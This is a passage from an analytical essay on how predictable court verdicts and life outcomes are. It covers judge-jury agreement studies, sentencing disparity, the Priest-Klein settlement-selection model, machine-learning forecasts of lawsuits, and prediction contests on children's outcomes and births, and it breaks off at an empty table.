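With a disagreement rate of 22%, forecasts can be at most 78% accurate if 44% of the cases are equally likely to go either way and the rest are certain, but up to 87% accurate if every case has an 87% chance of ending in its more likely outcome.

### Judge and jury at the same trial

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the study with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The judges gave their answers before they heard the jury's verdict.

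| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Agreement | 78% | 75% |

In both columns, a hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal. If hung juries count as disagreements instead, agreement falls to 75% for the earlier trials and 71% for the later ones.

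These figures are high in large part because both judges and juries usually convict. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) calculated that, in both sets of trials, a judge and a jury would agree 62% of the time if each convicted at its usual rate without looking at the case.

Judge and jury disagreed in 22% of the 1950s trials. If the two were interchangeable, meaning that each had the same chance of convicting in any given case, this rate would put the ceiling on forecasting accuracy between 78% and 87% and the best possible Brier score at 0.11. But they aren't interchangeable, because juries are more lenient. Juries acquitted 33% of defendants in these trials, and judges would have acquitted 17%.

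If judges and juries were both perfectly consistent, and differed only in that juries required more evidence, they would still disagree in 16% of trials. None of this disagreement would be due to chance, so a forecaster who had learned how much evidence juries required would always be right. Up to 16 of the 22 percentage points of disagreement might therefore come from a difference in standards.

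The later trials fit this explanation. In the 149 cases where judges rated the evidence as middling, the judges would have convicted in 116 and the juries convicted in 91. Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence freed juries to act on values outside the law, an idea that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) revisits. If jurors' sympathies follow a pattern, a forecaster can learn it, and the true ceiling may be higher than 87%.

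The lower limit of 78% is better supported, because the judge's opinion can serve as a forecast. Someone who asked the judge for a verdict as the jury went out, and predicted that the jury would agree, would have been right in about 78% of the 1950s trials. Always predicting a conviction would have been right in 67%. So a forecaster could beat the base rate for criminal juries by 11 points, although the judge had sat through the whole trial.

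In Los Angeles and Maricopa County, the judge's opinion matched the verdict 88% and 89% of the time, above the supposed limit of 87%. In the Bronx and Washington, it matched 66% and 64% of the time. Each figure comes from fewer than 80 trials, but the gap between the two pairs of places is too large to be chance. There is probably no single limit for American juries. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that prosecutors and defense lawyers may send different kinds of cases to trial in different places, so the figures do not show that Bronx juries are more erratic than Los Angeles juries given the same evidence.

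Disagreement also depends heavily on how strong the evidence is. Kalven and Zeisel asked judges whether each case had been clear or close. In a subset of the trials, according to Spencer, judge and jury agreed in 614 of 675 clear cases (91%) but 307 of 516 close ones (59%). Applying the formula to each group gives a highest possible ceiling of 95% for the clear cases and 72% for the close ones. That is 85% on average across all the cases, compared with 87% when the formula is applied to them together. Sorting the cases more finely by the strength of the evidence would lower the estimate further.

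Spencer used the same algebra to answer a different question, how often juries reach the correct verdict. If a judge and a jury are each correct with probability p, and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

which is the upper limit of the ceiling in another form, because agreement is 1 − d. With hung juries left out, the answer is 89% for the 1950s trials and 87% for the later ones. Spencer thinks that these figures probably flatter juries, since judge and jury hear the same misleading evidence and may both be wrong. For a forecaster, shared mistakes are harmless. A false confession that fools everyone leads to a wrong verdict that is easy to predict.

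In civil trials, the judge may be a better stand-in for a second jury. Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and civil juries also agreed 78% of the time, but *Jury Research in America Its Past and Future* notes that when they disagreed, neither was more likely to favor the plaintiff. The range of 78% to 87% is therefore more believable for civil cases, but it is still uncertain because juries could favor plaintiffs in some kinds of suit and defendants in others, which would cancel out in the total.

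If the best possible Brier score is near 0.11, chance explains less than half of the 0.27 implied by the trial lawyers' forecasts in the 2010 study. The comparison is loose because those forecasts covered more than verdicts. Still, a lawyer who blames a record like that on unpredictable juries is probably blaming them too much.

### Sums of money

Verdicts on damages seem to be more erratic than verdicts on guilt. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied punitive damages, which juries add to punish a defendant, and found that deliberation made these awards more erratic and unpredictable.

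This is partly because awards tended to rise during discussion. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry," in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When people rated on a scale how severely the defendant deserved to be punished, instead of naming a sum, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

Dollar awards, unlike ratings on a scale, have no upper limit. Two juries could agree completely that a company behaved very badly, yet one might consider $500,000 a heavy punishment and the other $10 million. A forecaster who must give one figure will often be far off, even after judging the jury's anger correctly. Forecasting only whether the award will exceed a certain amount still involves chance, most of all when that amount is near the middle of the range that juries might choose.

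### One file, many judges

Judges can be given identical cases on paper, and in 1974 the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont agreed to test themselves this way. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent the same files to 50 judges, five a week for six weeks. Each file was a presentence report, which describes a convicted defendant's crime and background, and each judge returned a sentence. The researchers chose the first twenty cases to represent the courts' ordinary work. Here are five of them:

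| Case | Harshest sentence | Middle sentence | Mildest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| 4 | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| 7 | 2 years in prison | 1 year in prison | 1 year's probation |
| 12 | 1 year in prison | 1 month in prison, 11 months' probation | 6 months' probation |
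| 17 | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

The differences came from many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In case 1, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six others gave five years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to send the defendant to prison. In case 12, between 23 and 32 of the 44 usable sentences included prison, so a forecaster who did not know which judge had the file could have correctly predicted whether the sentence would include prison at most 73% of the time.

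The judges never saw these defendants in person, which may have changed some sentences. Parole also reduced the practical differences between sentences. In case 1, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the minimum time before parole ranged from one year to less than seven. Congress replaced this system with sentencing guidelines in the 1980s, so judges in 1974 had more discretion than judges do today.

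Partridge and Eldridge found that nearly every judge was harsher than colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others, and they could find no pattern that explained it. Judges with long experience on the bench agreed with each other no more than newer judges did. Knowing only a judge's average severity would therefore have helped a forecaster little.

In other courts, a judge's record is far more informative. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared how often American immigration judges granted asylum to people from the same country. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had an 88% chance of winning asylum with one judge and a 5% chance with another. If those two judges split a set of similar cases equally, they would grant asylum in about 47% of them. A forecaster who didn't know which judge had each case would therefore always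 predict a refusal and be right only 53% of the time. A forecaster who did know would be right 88% of the time with one judge and 95% with the other.

Zambrano found something similar, though less extreme, in the French child custody rulings. Models trained on one judge's past rulings were more accurate than a model trained on 20 to 100 times as much data from many judges. The general model's F1 score was 82.63%, about 10 points below that of the best single-judge model, though the typical gap was smaller. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges' rulings, which suggests they had learned something particular to each judge. All the models drew on the finished rulings, but the gap between them is still some evidence that the judge matters.

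Judges can also depart from what the law suggests in ways that a forecaster can learn. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges the file of a war-crimes appeal, based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which was legally irrelevant, and whether the main precedent pointed toward upholding or reversing the conviction. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that the judges gave little weight to the precedent and ruled more often for the remorseful defendant. Law students given the same case did the reverse.

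An effect like this makes judges less faithful to the law, but no harder to forecast if the forecaster knows about it. It could mislead a forecaster who relies on legal analysis alone. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and it followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as the students had. Other models they tried mostly did the same. Asking such a model how it would decide a case is therefore different from asking it how a judge will, and the answers may differ most when the defendant is especially likeable or unpleasant.

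An unknown judge should be harder to forecast than an unknown jury. If 60% of judges would rule for the plaintiff and the court assigns one at random, the best forecast is right 60% of the time. Twelve jurors from a pool with the same division of opinion would decide for the plaintiff about 75% of the time, because a group's decisions vary less than a single person's. Once the court has named the judge, the judge becomes easier to forecast than the jury, because the forecaster can study the judge's past rulings. The jurors are unknown until the lawyers finish selecting them, and even then the jury has no record. How much knowing the judge improves forecasts varies from court to court, and in ordinary civil suits it seems to help only a little.

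Even a forecaster who knew which judge would decide a case would still be somewhat uncertain, because the same judge might decide the same file differently on another day. Partridge and Eldridge left this variation out of their definition of disparity. It is hard to measure, because a judge who sees a file twice may remember the first decision.

The same nine justices hear nearly every Supreme Court case, so the selection of jurors or judges adds no uncertainty, and there is no second bench whose rulings could be compared with theirs. The ceilings on accuracy for juries therefore don't apply to forecasts of the Court's decisions. Stiglitz's model was right in 82% of cases in the 2024 term, and nobody knows how much of the remaining 18% a better forecaster could have gotten right.

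## Whether tried cases are hard to predict because easy ones settle

Verdicts may be hard to forecast because parties settle the cases with obvious outcomes. Only the doubtful cases would then reach a judge or jury, so forecasters scored on verdicts would be tested on the hardest ones.

George Priest, a law professor, and Benjamin Klein, an economist, turned this idea into a model in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard.

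### How two forecasts produce a trial

Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning expects $70,000 from a trial, minus the $10,000 cost, and will not settle for less than $60,000. If the defendant thinks the plaintiff has a 40% chance, the defendant expects to lose $40,000 and spend $10,000, so will pay at most $50,000. No settlement satisfies both, so the case goes to trial.

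| Plaintiff's chance, by the plaintiff's estimate | Plaintiff's chance, by the defendant's estimate | Least the plaintiff will take | Most the defendant will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | $60,000 | $50,000 | Trial |
| 60% | 45% | $50,000 | $55,000 | Settlement |
| 95% | 80% | $85,000 | $90,000 | Settlement |
| 65% | 35% | $55,000 | $45,000 | Trial |

The general rule is that a trial follows when

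Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

Here Pₚ and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. In the example the threshold is $20,000 / $100,000, or 20 percentage points.

Whether a case settles depends on the gap between the two sides' estimates. The plaintiff in the third row has a very strong claim, but both sides know it, so they settle. In the last row, each lawyer gives their own client a 65% chance. That was the average for lawyers on both sides of civil suits in the 2010 study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, though they were forecasting whether they would meet their own goals rather than the verdict. In this example, overconfidence of that size on both sides would be enough to cause a trial.

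The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If the same two parties were fighting over $1 million, they would go to court whenever the gap exceeded 2 points.

### Why the close cases remain

To explain why the gap is wider in some disputes than in others, Priest and Klein placed every dispute on a line. In a negligence case, the position depends on how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins if the case lies to the right of it and loses if it lies to the left. Neither side knows exactly where the case lies, so each estimates its position with some random error and works out the chance that the true position is to the right of the standard.

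In an example from *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard and the defendant's falls one standard error to the left. The plaintiff then puts its chance of winning at 50%, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%, a gap of 34 points. If both estimates move two standard errors further left, the chances fall to about 2% and 0.1%, a gap of only 2 points. The two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but both now expect the defendant to win.

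With a threshold of 20 points, the model implies that a dispute exactly on the standard goes to trial about 32% of the time. The rate falls to about 25% for disputes one standard error away, 9% at two standard errors, and 1% at three.

Selection this strong can make plaintiffs' win rate at trial nearly even when the underlying disputes are one-sided. In a set of 1,000 disputes, 600 might lie three standard errors on the defendant's side, 200 one standard error on the defendant's side, and 200 one standard error on the plaintiff's. If all went to trial, plaintiffs would win 20%. Under the model, only about 106 go to trial, roughly 8 from the first group and 49 from each of the others, and plaintiffs win 46% of them. As both sides' errors shrink toward zero, the win rate approaches 50% and the number of trials approaches zero.

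In this model, the facts alone determine the winner, so a second jury would always return the same verdict and the prediction ceiling is 100%. Trials are hard to forecast only because the parties cannot tell which side of the standard their case falls on. A forecaster who could measure the facts better than the parties would be right nearly every time.

### Where the prediction fails

The even split requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. Suppose a doctor who loses at trial would pay $100,000 and also suffer $50,000 of damage to their reputation. A doctor who sees a 40% chance of losing will now pay up to $70,000 to avoid trial, so the case in the first row of the table settles. The cases that still go to trial are mostly those in which the doctor is confident of winning, and plaintiffs win fewer than half of them.

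It also requires that neither side know much more than the other. In a common alternative model, the defendant knows the truth and the plaintiff can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Defendants who are likely to lose accept it and those likely to win refuse, so plaintiffs do badly at trial. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, Shavell (1996) used a simple model of litigation to prove the claim in the title. He also showed that one can draw no definite conclusions from the win rate at trial about how the settled cases would have ended. Gelbach (2016) found that any win rate is possible under the trial rule in the table above. The rule alone therefore does not produce an even split, which comes from Priest and Klein's added assumption of small, random errors.

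It is doubtful that the parties' real errors are small enough. Priest and Klein saw that only about 1% of American cases reached trial and inferred that the other 99% settled, which would mean the parties' forecasts were nearly perfect. But judges end many cases by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and report that it is often 20% or lower in other countries. Priest and Klein also took the trial threshold to be one-third, because lawyers working for a share of the winnings usually take a third. But Klerman and Lee point out that if a lawyer takes a third of either a settlement or a verdict, the client pays the same share both ways, so the fee can't be used to estimate what a settlement saves.

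For more than thirty years, nobody had proved Priest and Klein's predictions mathematically. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, tested six of the claims separately. They found that the win rate at trial does approach 50% as the parties' errors approach zero. Selection also moves the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial, but only for some mixtures of disputes.

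### What the evidence on selection shows

Direct tests are rare because they require information about settled cases. Klerman and Lee think the best is David Studdert and Michelle Mello's study of medical malpractice claims, in which experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not.

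Settlement does affect which malpractice cases go to trial, but a large share of those tried are weak rather than close, which should make their verdicts easier to forecast.

Daniel Klerman tested this again with thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time judges ignored the parties' settlements and took a jury's verdict anyway, so historians can see how the settled cases would have ended. The rates of guilty verdicts in settled and unsettled cases differed by 45 percentage points. Yet when Klerman, Lee and Eric Helland compared settlements with trial awards in New York City, they found almost no selection. The average settlement nearly equaled the average award multiplied by the plaintiffs' overall chance of winning.

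Most studies of trial win rates do not find 50%. The result that best fits Priest and Klein is Joel Waldfogel's 1995 finding that plaintiffs won close to half the time in kinds of cases that seldom went to trial (around 10%), but that win rates varied widely where trials were common. Siegelman and Waldfogel's *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* fitted the full model, including unequal stakes, to trial rates and win rates together, and the model matched the data for four of six types of case. Eisenberg and Farber's *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) examined more than 200,000 federal civil suits and found that those brought by individuals went to trial more often and succeeded less often. They attribute this to some individuals being unusually willing to sue, which would send weak claims to court as well as close ones.

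Klerman and Lee conclude that Priest and Klein's lasting contribution is the point that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. They find only modest support for an even split between plaintiff and defendant wins. They also reject Priest and Klein's view that one can learn nothing about the law or the quality of claims from win rates. In employment discrimination suits, for example, plaintiffs' win rate falls in recessions, when people who have lost a job and cannot find another are more likely to bring weak claims.

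The main lesson for forecasters is that the share of plaintiffs who win at trial is the right base rate for a case about to be tried but may be badly wrong for one just filed.

### Every lawsuit, including those that settle

Trial records cannot show how predictable cases were if they never went to trial. Lera and colleagues could measure this because they forecast settlements as well as wins and losses. Their data covered 102,721 lawsuits, with 835,190 filings and court orders. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases and won 22%, and 34% ended in a recorded settlement.

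A language model read each document, wrote a short summary and answered a fixed list of questions, such as what the area of law was and whether the defendant had admitted fault. The researchers then converted the texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the documents are similar. For every filing, they looked up the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had already ended and recorded how often the plaintiffs had won. Boosted trees combined 98 such facts into a probability for each of the three outcomes.

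The model's forecasts were right for 61% of the filings in the later cases that Lera and colleagues held back for testing. Always predicting settlement, the most common outcome among them, would have been right for 45%. When the model gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it was that confident of a loss, it was right 95% of the time. It was that confident in only about one filing in twenty. When it gave a win a middling probability, it was right about half the time. Its predictions of a win were right 77% of the time, but it predicted a win for only 40% of the filings from cases that plaintiffs went on to win.

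These results may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Lera and colleagues dropped cases whose documents gave conflicting outcomes, and these might have been hard to forecast. One of the 98 facts records whether a settlement is pending, so some correct forecasts may have come after the parties announced a deal. Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the model on cases from some states and tested it on cases from others.

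The outcomes of similar earlier cases helped the model most. Once it had those, the past records of the judge and the law firms added little. Judges and lawyers may still influence outcomes, since their effect may already show in how lawyers write the complaint and in how similar cases ended.

Adding the rest of the information to the basic facts raised accuracy only from 58% to 61%, and the gain came in the clearer cases. Lera and colleagues sorted the filings by entropy, which is higher when a forecast spreads its probability more evenly across the three outcomes. They then compared the full model with one that used only the basic facts. In the clearest fifteenth of filings, the two models made different predictions 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those instances. In the most uncertain fifteenth, their predictions differed 45% of the time, and the full model was right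 no more often than the basic one.

Forecasts made later in a lawsuit were no more certain either. Their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.77 among the earliest documents to 0.88 among the latest, but only because the easy cases had already ended. Among cases of the same final length it stayed between 0.82 and 0.84, about as uncertain as a forecast that gives three outcomes chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. This is the kind of selection Priest and Klein described, occurring throughout a lawsuit.

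However, most of the easy cases did not settle. Only about a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled. The share rose above half at low to moderate uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least predictable filings. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond and so lose by default judgment, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. Bargaining models assume that both parties contest the case. In the middle range, both sides face a real risk of losing, which gives them a reason to settle. At the uncertain end, their forecasts may be too far apart for them to agree on a settlement.

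Lera and colleagues acknowledge that their measure itself produces part of this pattern. A forecast can be nearly certain mostly when it predicts a win or a loss, and a maximally uncertain forecast by definition gives settlement a one-third probability. Some cases counted as clear losses may also have been private settlements that the court recorded as dismissals.

The selection of cases for trial may explain why two studies reached different results for torts, which are mostly injury claims. Lera and colleagues found that torts were the most predictable area of law among all filed cases, while disputes over business, intellectual property and property were the least. Waldfogel had inferred from cases that reached trial that the parties were more uncertain in torts than in contract or property cases. These findings could both be true if routine injury claims end early and only the doubtful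 ones reach a jury. Lera and colleagues could not check this because their data do not separate trials from judgments without a trial.

### A court that picks its own cases

Stiglitz points out that an observed win rate of 50% is weak evidence for Priest and Klein's theory, because half of the cases might have been certain wins and the other half certain losses. The theory is about the odds in each case before the decision, so Stiglitz used the language model's probabilities for the 2024 term.

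The theory has to be modified for the Supreme Court because the justices also choose which appeals to hear, and they are thought to prefer cases they want to reverse. A typical case should therefore be uncertain but lean toward reversal. Stiglitz's results match this. The predicted chances of reversal clustered around an average of 65%, and the outcome looked certain in very few cases. The average was highest in economic cases, at 69%, and lowest in criminal procedure, at 54%, where defendants have more at stake than prosecutors.

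But an uninformed forecaster would produce a similar pattern. Someone who gave every case in the term a 73% chance of reversal would have been perfectly calibrated and would have forecast no sure losers, even if some cases were one-sided. Stiglitz's model separates the cases to some extent, but it tends to fall back on the base rate when it has little information. Its forecasts may cluster in the middle as much because the model lacks information as because the cases were close. They also come too late to test the effect of settlement, because the model makes them at the end of oral argument, long after the parties had their main chances to settle.

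Stiglitz suggests a better test, building a model from information available for every federal appeal and comparing its forecasts for cases that reached the Supreme Court with its forecasts for those that did not. If the justices choose hard cases, forecasts for the first group should be closer to 50%. The comparison would also show how little we can learn about ordinary disputes from the Court's cases. The best models get about 80% of Supreme Court cases right, but contract claims may be much easier to predict or, on the evidence of Lera and colleagues, harder.

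### Chance, unsettled law and missing facts

A good forecast may fail by chance, depending on which judge the court assigned or who sat on the jury. It may also fail because the law was unsettled and competent judges could rule either way, or because the forecaster lacked a decisive fact, such as an email that neither side had filed or a witness who lost credibility under questioning. Forecasters can look for missing facts, but they can do little about chance.

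To measure chance in the decider, someone has to observe two decisions on the same case. Ordinary court records have only one. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, worked out how much they reveal when courts assign cases at random. Suppose two judges each rule for plaintiffs half the time. They might agree in every case or in none. In general, if the judges rule for plaintiffs at rates p and q, the share of cases on which they would disagree lies between

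|p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

Fischman tested this on two justices whose votes can be compared case by case. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas cast 29% of his votes in the liberal direction and Ruth Bader Ginsburg cast 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. The range is narrower when judges' rates are far apart. Two Miami immigration judges who granted asylum to 88% and 5% of Colombian applicants would disagree in 83% to 93% of cases, provided they received similar mixes of cases.

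Settlement can push disagreement among judges toward the top of its possible range. In Fischman's example, seven judges have rates that run from 10% to 60%. If they all rank cases from strong to weak in the same order, two of them picked at random will disagree 21% of the time. But if the parties settle the strong and weak cases before they know who the judge is, the remaining cases may all look about equally strong. The judges may then have no common ranking of them, and disagreement could reach 50.5%. Judges who are consistent over the whole range of disputes could therefore look erratic in the cases that reach them.

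Better data exist where several judges consider the same case. Fischman suggests surveys like Partridge and Eldridge's, panels of appeal judges, and sentencing councils, in which judges recommend a sentence for a real offender before discussing it with colleagues. The economist Henrik Sigstad has collected more than 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant, from five courts including a Norwegian and a Brazilian appeal court, according to BI Norwegian Business School (2026). Sigstad used them to check a method that economists apply to randomly assigned judges, but such votes would also show how often judges split. They may understate disagreement, because judges on a panel talk to one another and often prefer to agree.

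Unsettled law is harder to isolate, because a disagreement between judges can also mean that one of them is wrong. Fischman shows that records of outcomes limit the possible combinations of open cases and mistakes but cannot determine which combination is correct. If neither Miami judge ever made a mistake, the law must have left at least 83% of the cases open. If the law had a right answer in every case, the two judges' error rates must have averaged at least 41.5%.

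Unsettled law also need not cause forecasting errors. Where statutes and precedents do not settle a case, judges may still follow their politics, and a forecaster can learn those, as Stiglitz's model did in the disputed cases of June. The model forecasts criminal procedure cases less well, perhaps because the law there is unsettled, because the model has learned the subject poorly, or because defendants bring more doubtful claims. Stiglitz notes that with more cases, one could check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated within each subject. Good calibration would make a fault in the model a less likely explanation. Lera and colleagues propose linking each forecast to the legal question that decided the case. Giving a group of judges the same agreed facts and asking them only how the law applies would also help, since missing evidence could not then explain a split.

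Missing facts are the most likely source of reducible error. Lera and colleagues cannot tell how much of their model's uncertainty comes from unfiled evidence and private negotiations, so they treat its accuracy as a lower bound. Measuring the effect of missing facts would require forecasts of the same lawsuits by people with different information. Researchers could collect sealed probabilities from the lawyers on both sides on the day the model makes its forecast, and from the judge after the evidence is in but before the verdict. If the judge's forecasts were much more accurate than the model's, the record had left out important facts. If a second jury watched the same trials, its verdicts would show how much of the remaining error was due to chance. Kalven and Zeisel collected the judges' part of this data in the 1950s, when there was no model to compare it with.

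## What verdicts show about forecasting other human decisions

Jury verdicts can be hard to forecast, even though a trial should be a good place to forecast a human choice. Everyone knows the question in advance, both sides present their evidence in public, and the jurors have sworn to ignore everything else. The trial lawyers in the 2010 study still scored worse than if they had given every case a 50% chance, and judges who sat through the evidence disagreed with the jury in about a fifth of criminal trials.

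Forecasters often get verdicts wrong even with a full record of the case, so they may do no better with choices that leave no record, such as whether a couple will have a child. But verdicts may be a special case. The parties may have settled the easier disputes, leaving the rest to a few strangers who decide once, in private. If so, forecasts of ordinary decisions should be much better.

### Outcomes that nobody filtered

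In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, presents the results. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. The teams had nearly 13,000 facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For about 2,100 of the families, they also had six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether a parent had lost a job. They had to predict the same six outcomes for other families.

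The organizers scored the models with R², which works like the skill score. A model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best scores for the six outcomes ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well. Measuring accuracy instead would have hidden how poorly the models predicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on measuring predictions, reports that only 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, so predicting "no eviction" every time would have been right about 94% of the time.

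*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests 484 outcomes from the same study, in case the original six were an unlucky choice. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. These figures come from half of the families, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check.

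A few outcomes were much easier to predict, mostly ones that change slowly. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other and 0.53 for household income. It was 0.62 for the child's height, but a model that used only sex and height at age nine did equally well.

| Forecast | Skill score or R² |
|---|---|
| Household income when the child is 15 (Cantrell and colleagues) | 0.53 |
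| Justices' votes, 2024 term (Stiglitz) | 0.25 |
| School grades at 15, best of the Challenge | 0.19 |
| Supreme Court winners, 2024 term (Stiglitz) | 0.18 |
| Median of 484 outcomes at 15 (Cantrell and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| Trial lawyers reaching their own goals (Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues) | about −0.10 |

By this measure, the Supreme Court is not unusually hard to forecast. Stiglitz's model did about as well at predicting who won cases as the best Challenge team did at predicting school grades, although nobody had chosen the children for being hard to predict. Outcomes can therefore be hard to predict even when no settlement process has removed the easy cases. But the teams were forecasting six years ahead, and Stiglitz's model only months or weeks. Many of the Challenge's outcomes, such as being laid off, are also not decisions by the person concerned.

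### Why the forecasts of children's lives failed

Sara McLanahan, the sociologist who led the study, saw two possible explanations, that luck matters a great deal in people's lives or that social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020).

To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had grades far from what the best model had predicted. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a girl they call Bella, who reported 1.50. Her father had died after the researchers collected the last of the data the model used, and her mother had become depressed. Charles, whose predicted average was 3.15, reported 1.75. In the one term that counted, he had attended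 an online school from the family's basement, where he often played video games. His mother then moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

Other causes were present before age nine, but no survey had recorded them properly. Lola did better than the model predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbor had gotten her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of any forecast into two parts:

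Expected squared error = variation among people with identical records + squared error in estimating the average for those people

A better model can reduce only the error in estimating the average outcome for people with identical records. The variation among those people shrinks only if the forecaster collects more facts or forecasts closer to the event. But adding facts makes each combination of them rarer and its average harder to learn. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

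Courtroom forecasters face the same trade-off, but fewer events can change the outcome after a forecast made when the jury begins deliberating than after a forecast about a child's life made at age nine. A trial lawyer who forecasts a verdict a year ahead is in a position closer to that of the Challenge teams, because a witness may die or a judge may exclude a document in the meantime.

### A choice that people can announce

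Having a child is closer to a decision, and people can say beforehand what they intend. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering the whole population, with about 4 million people to learn from. Others used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 987 people to learn from.

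The best model built on survey data predicted births with an F1 score of 0.76, against 0.59 for the best model built on registers. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to get, but the register model also made larger errors when the researchers tested both on the same people. A model using only what about a thousand people had said about their plans scored 0.64, better than any model built on the official records of four million.

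Unlike people making most personal choices, jurors cannot say what they will decide before they have heard the case, and afterward nobody may ask them until they have delivered the verdict. This difference supports the view that verdicts are a special case. But even for a personal choice such as having a child, the best model missed a third of the people who had one. Stated plans were also sometimes wrong, as 12 of 337 partnered women who said they expected no more children had one within three years.

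Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was chance. In their simulation, the forecaster knew each person's age, partnership and plans perfectly, but how long conception took, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed were random. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The researchers think the true limit is lower, because their simulated couples never change or postpone their plans.

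Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to statements of this kind. They argue that an outcome is predictable or unpredictable only relative to some set of information, and that nobody can know when all the reducible error has been removed. They are right that such a ceiling can rise. If doctors learned to measure a couple's fertility precisely, forecasters could collect information on part of what Sivak and colleagues treat as chance. The ceiling for juries can rise too, because a ceiling calculated from disagreement applies to someone who knows the case but not the jurors. But a person who has to decide today can use only the information available now, so a ceiling relative to that information is the useful one.

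### The same person asked twice

Two juries may disagree because they contain different people, or because the same people would not always decide alike. Courts offer almost no way to separate these explanations, but researchers can survey the same people twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults many questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and asked them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

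Forecasters could exceed this figure. If a woman would say "yes" to a question on 80% of occasions, repeating her last answer will be right 68% of the time, but always forecasting "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions as for two juries, 79.5% agreement puts the best possible accuracy between 79.5% and 88%. If people remembered their earlier answers, the true limit is lower.

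Park and colleagues then had a language model answer as each person would. The current version of their paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than was available in 2024.

| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
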